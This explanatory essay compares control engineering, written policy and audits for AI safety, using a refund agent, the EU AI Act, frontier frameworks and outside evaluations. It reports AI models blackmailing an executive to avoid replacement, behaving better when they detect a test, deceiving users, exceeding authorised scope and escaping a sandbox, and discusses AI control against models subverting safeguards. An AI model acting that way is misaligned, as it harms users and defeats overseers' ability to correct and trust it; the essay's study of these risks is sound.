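# Control-theoretic, policy-based and audit-based approaches to AI safety

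## What control, written policy and audit mean for an AI system

There are three kinds of method for keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe: written policy, audit and control. Written policy consists of rules, standards and commitments addressed to people and organisations, such as a company handbook or a national law. An audit checks a system, or the company that developed it, against stated criteria, usually at one time and on a sample. Control, in the engineering sense, puts the safeguard inside the running system, where sensors measure what the system does and other components use the measurements to correct or stop it.

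Control engineering was developed for physical machines. Spinning governors kept steam engines at a steady speed from the 1780s, and by the second half of the twentieth century engineers had the mathematics to keep aircraft, power grids and chemical plants within bounds. Its use on AI agents is recent. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that it suits them for the same reason it suited jet engines. Engineers didn't need a complete description of a jet engine, because they could measure and correct a few quantities that mattered. Nobody can describe a large AI model completely either. Much of the disagreement is over whether a model's behaviour can be measured as readily as a temperature.

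### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes the text so far, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the program again until the reply is complete. The model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers. How each layer changes the activations depends on another set of numbers, the model's weights. Modern models have between a billion and a trillion weights, which developers set during training and then freeze.

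The model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and lets it act over many steps. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define an AI agent as one that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks of several steps and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. The mechanism is simple. Some of the model's output goes to the user as a reply. Other output has a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises as a tool call, such as an order to refund $80 to a certain card, and the software carries it out. The result comes back to the model as more text, and the next step starts from there. Amo Alonso and Pavone write this loop as

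a_n = Φ(c_n),  c_{n+1} = ψ(c_n, a_n)

where c_n is the context (all the text the model has to work with at step n), a_n is the action, Φ is the whole model and ψ is the response of the outside world. Developers train Φ. They have no such hold on ψ, which consists of customers, banks and databases.

### One refund, three safeguards

For example, an online shop might use an AI agent to answer customers and pay refunds. The shop's written policy allows a refund within 30 days of purchase, up to the price paid, and only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A staff member must approve any refund over $500. Staff read the policy, and the developer copies it into the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Nothing in this arrangement physically prevents a wrong payment, so the policy works only to the extent that staff and the model follow it.

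Once a year, auditors compare a sample of refunds with the policy. Suppose the agent pays 50,000 refunds a year, 1% of them break the policy, and the auditors examine 200. On average they will find two bad refunds, but there is about a 13% chance that they find none. If only one refund in a thousand is bad, the chance of finding none rises to about 82%, although the shop has still made 50 wrong payments. The audit also happens after the money has been paid. Its advantage is breadth, because auditors can read entire conversations, ask who set the $500 limit and why, and notice a kind of mistake that no rule mentions.

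The shop can also put software between the agent and the payment system to check every proposed refund before the money moves. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes such a check for agents built on large language models (LLMs), using a retailer with the same rule on payment methods. A refund call goes through only if the payment method matches the one recorded for the order or has a name containing "gift_card". In the paper's example, a customer tries to divert a refund to a PayPal account, and the agent refuses and passes the matter to a human. The written rule requires an "existing" gift card, but the coded rule tests only for the name of a gift card. A second check can close that gap. The database in *τ-bench* (2024), a test environment for customer-service agents, rejects any payment method missing from the customer's profile. Other rules in the same environment,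 such as how many bags an airline passenger must pay for, are not checked by software, so the agent has to apply them correctly on its own.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) shows why putting the policy in the model's instructions may not be enough. In one test, a simulated customer demanded that the agent cancel and refund a cheap airline booking. The airline's policy ruled that out, because the booking was more than 24 hours old and uninsured and the airline had not cancelled the flight. The model had the policy in its instructions and had just retrieved the booking record, but it still generated the cancellation call. A check that the developers call the gate blocked the call. The gate is also limited, because it uses only records that the agent has already fetched and covers only the rules that a developer has turned into code, twelve for the retail setting and ten for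 the airline.

### Plant, sensor and feedback

In control engineering, the "plant" is the system being controlled. In the shop, it is the agent together with the accounts it can alter. The plant's state is the set of facts that, with future inputs, determine what it does next: the conversation so far, the order record and the sum already refunded. A sensor measures part of that state, for example by comparing the payment log with the orders. The target is the value the shop wants, such as a maximum of 0.5% of refunds breaking the policy. A disturbance is an outside influence that pushes the plant off target, such as a rush of returns after the holidays or a wave of customers who lie about what they bought. The controller uses the gap between measurement and target to compute a correction, which here could be a lower threshold for human approval.

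If the shop writes careful instructions but never measures the outcome, it is running the agent open-loop. In a closed loop, the measurement affects the next action. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* illustrates the difference with a car's cruise control. Near 65 mph, each extra degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill slope subtracts 5 mph, so the speed is y = 10u − 5w, where u is the throttle angle and w is the slope. An open-loop controller sets the throttle once from the desired speed r, using u = r/10. The speed is then r − 5w, so a 1% hill lowers it by 5 mph, an error of 7.69% at 65 mph.

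A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets u = 10(r − y). Putting this into the first equation gives

y = (100r − 5w) / 101

and the same hill now costs 5/101 of a mile per hour, or about 0.08% of the speed. The controller has no information about the hill. It has only the speedometer. There is a small price, since the car settles at 99% of the desired speed even on the flat, which designers correct by setting the reference slightly high. Faulty knowledge of the plant matters less too. If the engine responds 10% more weakly than the designer assumed, the open-loop car on a level road runs 10% slow, while the closed-loop car loses about a tenth of one per cent.

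Feedback is attractive for language models because operators can correct errors without knowing their cause. The shop does not need to know why wrong refunds rose from 0.5% to 2% after a product launch. It can lower the approval threshold from $500 to $200 the same day and raise it again when the rate falls. But the correction can be too strong. A public-address system squeals when its amplifier is turned up too far, because each sound from the loudspeakers re-enters the microphone louder than before. Similarly, if the shop cut its threshold sharply after every bad hour and raised it after every good one, it could alternate between overloading staff and leaving payments unchecked.

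FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online summary of a control textbook's opening chapter, also points out that a feedback loop carries its sensor's errors into the system. A thermostat beside a roaring fire keeps the heating off, so the study stays cold. The cruise-control chapter also tells the story of a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

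The refund agent has a similar problem, because a sensor on its payment log records payments but not what the agent tells the customer. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit. A wrong reply promises the money or falsely claims that the agent has passed the request to the finance department. No payment is made, so the log shows nothing wrong. In the simulated shop of *trajectory-judge* (2026), replies likewise reach only the customer and change no records. Real customers rely on such replies. Amo Alonso and Pavone recount that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement-fare policy.

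### Correcting, enforcing and reporting

The word "control" often covers several different tasks. Bengio and colleagues use it for monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, "often in a feedback loop". The differences between these tasks become clear when we consider what each would involve if the system issued a single bad refund.

Feedback control steers a system towards a target and needs errors to work. A loop that holds the share of wrong refunds at 0.5% meets its target even though one refund in two hundred breaks the policy. That may be acceptable for small sums, but it doesn't prevent a single wrong refund of $50,000.

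Constraint enforcement keeps the system inside a safe set of acceptable states at every step. The shop's safe set might contain all states in which no order has had more refunded than the customer paid. In runtime enforcement, a gate blocks, changes or delays a refund before it takes effect. When the state consists of continuous quantities such as speed and distance, engineers can use barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of the safe set. For software agents, developers more often write rules on the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before paying a refund. A gate doesn't steer the system toward a target, so one that blocked every refund would keep the system in the safe set even though the shop would lose its customers.

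A runtime monitor checks behaviour while the system runs, and it may only report what it finds. If it flags a suspicious refund but the payment still goes through, the shop has a record and perhaps a chance to recover the money. The alert's usefulness depends on who reads it and how soon.

One device can combine these jobs. The gate that Uddin and colleagues built has three possible verdicts. "Allow" lets the call through and "block" refuses the action, so both are enforcement. "Revise" creates a feedback loop by removing the call and sending the model the rule it broke, so that the next attempt can differ. *The CASE Framework* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that designs of this kind have outperformed filters that can only allow or block.

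*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the aim of "AI control" research as effective monitoring and intervention even if the AI system is actively trying to subvert the safeguards. This research programme is distinct from control theory.

### Where one can intervene

Training is the earliest point at which developers can shape a model's behaviour. They score its answers and adjust the weights so that better answers become more likely. Because this process compares behaviour with a goal and corrects the difference, Amo Alonso and Pavone count it as feedback too, though the slowest kind. Its weakness is that developers cannot anticipate every customer, order and dispute that the agent will meet.

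Activation steering uses software to change a model's activations as it generates text, which can be done even after the weights are fixed. The sensor estimates some property of the text in progress, such as its hostility, from the activations, and the actuator (the part that carries out the correction) shifts them. This requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model from another company usually lacks.

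The shop can always act on the agent's outputs. An output filter can hold back a reply that promises a refund the policy does not allow, which a gate on payments would miss. A gate on tool calls can stop the payment itself. The organisation decides whether the agent may pay refunds at all, who is on duty to approve the large ones, and when to switch the agent off. Laws and standards act mainly through the people who make those decisions.

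| Safeguard | When it acts | Evidence it uses | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written refund policy | Before deployment, and at each revision | Past experience and foreseen cases | What staff do, and the limits and instructions they give the agent |
| Yearly audit | Up to a year after payment | A sample of refunds, with conversations and company records | Later policy, design and staffing |
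| Runtime monitor | During or just after each refund | Conversations and logs that software can read | Nothing directly; it alerts a person |
| Gate on each refund | Between the tool call and the payment | The proposed refund and the order record | That one payment |
| Feedback loop on the error rate | Day by day | The measured share of wrong refunds | The approval threshold or another setting |

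The faster safeguards apply limits set by the slower ones. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) tested a refund agent behind a gate on 200 simulated requests. The agent proposed 847 actions, and the gate allowed 423, denied 312 and sent 112 to a human. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, and 89 of the 312 denied actions would have gone through. The gate applied its rule correctly both times, but it could not determine which limit was right. The shop has to decide that in its written policy.

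## The case for written policies and checklists

A gate on refunds is useful only after somebody has decided to let a machine pay refunds. Supporters of written policy think such decisions matter most, because a company chooses whether to build and release a system before there is much behaviour to measure. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, makes this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, including whether, when a model looks wrong, developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

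A written rule also makes someone answerable. If the shop's policy puts the head of payments in charge of the $500 limit, customers, colleagues and courts know whom to ask about it, which they couldn't learn from a payment log. Laws also carry penalties. Under the EU AI Act, a large company that breaches its duties on high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A law also binds a company's competitors at the same time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation. A company that waits while its rivals go ahead may lose customers to them, and a rule that covers everyone removes much of that risk.

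Some questions are also for the public to decide, and no sensor can answer them. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes how EU legislators in 2026 tightened the restrictions on AI that produces intimate images of real people without their consent. Other harms can be measured in principle, but nobody yet knows how to do it well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections, among the severe risks the company must manage, although OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. Unlike a feedback controller, which needs a measurement before it can act, a policy can make a company responsible for a harm before anyone can measure it.

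### What the main instruments require

Much of this work uses checklists, lists of steps or documents whose completion counts as evidence of safety. The EU AI Act, published in 2024, is the most demanding instrument. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, including software for judging loan applicants.

Suppose a bank buys such a program. Its builder must run a risk management process for as long as the program is in use. The builder's staff list the foreseeable harms, such as unfair refusals to one group of applicants, then reduce them, test the result and repeat the process as new evidence arrives. The program must also log events automatically, so that an investigator can reconstruct why it refused a loan. The builder must design the program so that a person can understand and override its output and stop the program, and the bank must assign this oversight to someone with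 the training and authority to do it. The builder must also keep collecting data on how the program performs after the sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. These data go back into the risk assessment, which creates a slow feedback loop run by people.

None of this binds the bank's supplier yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses, which include lending and hiring. Rules for AI inside regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The rules for lending and hiring were originally due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

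One reason was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised) is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" testing or logging means. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard for the Act, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU only gained time.

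The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. But the shop still has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, because the duty to disclose chatbots kept its August 2026 start date (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

Organisations can also adopt voluntary frameworks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and divided the work into four functions. "Govern" covers assigning responsibility and setting rules. "Map" covers establishing where a system will operate and whom it could hurt. "Measure" covers testing for those harms, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them, which can mean not deploying the system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI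 work, including planning, internal checks and regular improvement. Outside bodies can certify that a company meets the standard, but the certificate applies to the management system, so the shop could earn one and still have a refund agent that makes mistakes.

Companies that build the most capable models have written their own frontier safety frameworks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out the basic idea in 2023. A developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, these company policies have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

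### From a statute to an engineer's task

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet that duty. The document covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in one incident. These thresholds are much lower than those in the company's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

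OpenAI then divides the harm into categories, including cyberattack, and describes three tiers of capability for each established category. At the top cyber tier, a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help. A model also reaches this tier if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

An engineer cannot test that description directly, so before release the engineer runs evaluations, which are test problems that stand in for the real danger, and compares the model's performance with levels OpenAI set beforehand. A high score leads to closer study, which may include attacks by human experts and tests by outside organisations. OpenAI then decides whether the model has reached the tier and whether its safeguards leave an acceptable risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company must document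 its reasons for accepting it, and if the risk is too high, it does not deploy the model.

People exercise discretion at almost every step. Someone chooses the test problems and the score that triggers further study. Deciding whether a model has reached a tier requires a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, as does deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership may reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

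Discretion can also make the company more cautious. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. A rule based only on test scores might have allowed weaker safeguards for those models.

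### Decisions that followed a policy, and one that undid it

OpenAI's cyber threshold was seriously tested in the summer of 2026. The company's 2025 policy required it to halt further development if a model reached the "Critical" level, which matches the top tier described above, until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach that level. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards.

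The sequence fits the written rule closely, but the rule was not the only influence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath linked the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Such an event might have stopped training even at a company with no policy.

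A few weeks later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and whether it reported the actions it had taken. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

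This is strong evidence that an internal standard can stop a release that a company wants to make, but it is less clear that a published rule was responsible. The capability thresholds in the 2025 policy cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The policy mentions deception only as a subject for further research. The newer governance framework includes deception and unauthorised action under "loss of control", but describes most of the tiers in that category as exploratory. Managers may have applied a separate release standard, or judged that the results were bad enough to stop the release.

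Voluntary rules can be fragile. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, an executive said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, external review and recommendations for the whole industry. By July the company had revised it four more times.

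Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Critics saw it as a broken promise, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. The critics have a point, because the company removed the promise when keeping it looked burdensome, which is when a promise matters.

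Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had nonetheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company can pause without having promised to, but it can also resume whenever it likes, and outsiders have no agreed condition to hold it to. Amodei's essay announcing the pause also proposed principles for AI legislation, which could set such a condition and apply it to competitors.

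### Whether paperwork reduces harm

It is easier to observe that a policy changed a decision than that it prevented harm. Nobody knows what damage GPT-6.1 Astra would have done. Nobody can measure the effects of the EU's high-risk duties yet, because they do not apply until December 2027. ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since the end of 2023, and a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would mislead because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. A useful study would follow similar companies before and after they adopted the standard and count incidents the same way throughout.

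Surgery has better data on checklists, and the results are mixed. After eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. In Ontario, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65% after 101 hospitals adopted surgical checklists, a difference that could have been due to chance. The results may differ because some teams used the list to stop and talk, while others only ticked the boxes.

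Written policies can require more than a completed checklist. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk backed by evidence. A safety case has to explain why a test result justifies going ahead, whereas a checklist can simply record that the test took place. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

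### More documents, less control

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposes that regulatory pressure can make an organisation's governance more visible while weakening its control over its AI, by which he means the ability to change or stop a system. The organisation may add committees, ethics policies and compliance reports while that ability declines.

The bank with the loan program shows how this might happen. New rules lead it to divide responsibility among its legal, compliance, data and technology departments, until no single person may switch the program off. It appoints an ethics committee that can advise but cannot veto. To meet the growing requirements, it buys more tools from outside suppliers, who change their software in ways the bank can't inspect, although the bank remains accountable for the results. When the program starts refusing good applicants,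 staff wait for several committees to agree on a response, partly because each person fears being held liable for acting alone. Sociologists have long argued that daily practice can gradually depart from formal rules. Frimpong goes further, arguing that the added rules themselves take authority away from the people who could act.

Frimpong builds this conceptual argument from earlier theories of organisations, does not test it with data and does not claim that it holds everywhere. It would be hard to test because large banks with many committees also have complicated systems and many suppliers, which would make control difficult under any rules. Researchers could measure how long similar banks take to shut down a faulty program before and after new requirements arrive. If added oversight made shutdowns slower, that would support the hypothesis.

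Supporters of written policy can reply that the hypothesis counts against badly designed rules, and Frimpong does not oppose regulation. He proposes giving the people responsible for governance real power to pause a deployment and demand technical fixes, access to the information they need, and contractual rights to audit suppliers. An organisation would normally grant those powers in writing. The EU's human oversight duty already requires the bank to choose an overseer with the authority to act.

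OpenAI's arrangement only partly meets this test, because its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but the leadership decides. The refund shop could meet it more easily with a policy that names the manager on duty and lets that person switch off the agent without waiting for a committee. Developers could turn other parts of the policy into software checks, but somebody would still need the authority to stop the agent when it did harm that no check covered.

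## The case for audits and independent evaluation

A manager who can switch off an AI refund agent still needs somebody to notice when it is doing harm. The agent's developers may not notice, because their tests cover only the failures they thought of and because they have a product to sell. An outsider doesn't start with the developers' assumptions and may find problems they missed or hid.

A famous example comes from the car industry. In a study published in 2014, engineers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and recorded nitrogen oxide emissions many times the legal limit. Volkswagen's paperwork was in order, and the same models had passed the official laboratory tests because their software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on.

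Outside evaluators of AI have found less dramatic gaps. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

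METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey about model use, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

Outsiders can also examine the company, since a capable model is more dangerous when the company doesn't monitor it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not any company is releasing a model.

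The strongest reason for an audit may be that a person can look for a hazard nobody has specified. At the refund shop, an auditor might notice that the agent gives up sooner on customers who write poor English.

### What each examination needs

A compliance audit takes its criteria from a law or standard. The auditor needs documents, logs and interviews with staff, but often does not need access to the model. To check a hiring tool for bias, for example, the auditor may need only a table showing each applicant's sex and race and whether the tool selected them. A company can pass a compliance audit while doing harm that the criteria do not cover.

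Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Alignment evaluations measure whether it tends to do what its developers and users intend, even when it could get away with doing something else. For both, evaluators need at least to be able to send the model tasks and read its answers. METR (2026) had roughly this access, plus a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, when it tested the company's Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find tasks too difficult for it. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely on earlier trends and Anthropic's information to reach that judgment.

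Alignment evaluators usually also ask for the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it writes before it answers, and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Testers also need the right "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning about harnesses from Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face. A weaker model in a better harness could outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests the model alone may misjudge the agent that customers will use.

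In embedded assessment, outside staff work inside the developer for weeks or months. They need internal tools, training records and permission to talk to employees. The main argument for this arrangement is that it allows earlier testing. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before selling it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, contends that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

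### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose testers give an agent 3,000 tasks and it handles every one safely. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The testers can then ask how high p could be before a clean result would be surprising, which by convention means a chance below 5%. For n trials, the answer comes from

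(1 − p)^n = 0.05,  so  p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An agent that failed at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million actions. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. Testers would need about three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one in a million. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

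The formula also makes many real tests look more conclusive than they are. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and run each one many times. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times, and whether the agent fails depends mostly on the scenario, the testers have only about 30 independent observations. The upper bound is then close to 10% of scenarios.

Random samples can also miss rare events entirely, as with the yearly check of 200 refunds. Good auditors therefore look for faults deliberately. They invent a trick that a customer might play on the refund agent and try fifty versions of it. This is much better at finding faults, but it doesn't produce a failure rate, because nobody knows how often real customers will try the same trick. An audit report that gives both a failure rate and a list of faults needs both kinds of test.

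Even a perfect sample describes only the system the auditors sampled. The shop's supplier may replace the model next month, or the shop may give the agent a new tool for issuing store credit, which the 3,000 trials didn't test. Customers' behavior may change too. If someone posts a successful trick on a forum, 1% of customers start using it and it works half the time, the failure rate rises to at least 0.5%, or 5,000 failures in a million conversations, without any change to the agent.

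### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test, but language models can recognise a test without anyone intending them to, because tests often look artificial. For example, the company in the scenario may have a generic name, or the evidence of wrongdoing may appear conveniently in the first email.

Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which from real use. Their score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models at the time, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges.

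Models may behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 control of email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, they also told the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

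The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. Runs in which the model called the situation real may have differed in other ways, and what a model writes about its beliefs doesn't always reflect what drives its actions. Still, the gap is more than eightfold, in a direction that should worry an auditor.

A model's ability to recognize tests also undermines the sampling calculation. Suppose the model spots 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials then provide evidence about its conduct in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it spots every test, the trials provide no upper bound. Auditors can make tests more realistic, but models are also getting better at recognizing them. Auditors can also study records of real work, much as the engineers tested the cars on the road, but they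 need the developer's permission to see those records.

### New York City's audit law

Supporters of auditing often want governments to make it compulsory. New York City did this for automated hiring tools with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias within the year before its use, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the required calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability.

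In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as an applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

Those counts do not give a rate of lawbreaking, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't influence hiring enough to count. The law largely leaves that decision to the employer. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" to reflect this uncertainty.

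The New York State Comptroller later examined the city department responsible for enforcement. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about. Staff at the city's helpline failed to route three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls correctly. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

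This is good evidence for outside review, since a second set of examiners found far more than the first, but it gives little support to a mandate without an active enforcer. Neither study measured whether audited tools became fairer, so it is still unclear from New York's experience whether a bias audit works when an employer carries one out.

### Evaluators who stay

Because AI systems keep changing and models can recognise tests, one option is for evaluators to stay inside the company, where they can watch a model through training and study how the developer uses it for real work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should see the material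 and report their conclusions.

Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. It can require redactions within predefined categories, but it also decides what material falls into them.

METR published the first large result on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, using about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The evaluators guessed that AI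 accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

A test of a finished model could not have answered that question, but the public cannot check the answer. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just the predefined categories it announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

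Within a month, the redactions had become an issue in the British parliament. Anthropic declined to give the chair of a House of Commons committee the full report. On 4 December Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked instead for a confidential copy by 11 December. The request is reasonable. The risk of helping competitors explains why Anthropic would keep evidence out of a public report, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from legislators who agree to keep it secret.

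OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, to investigate whether models try to subvert the safeguards on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, evaluations and internal use among the places it will look.
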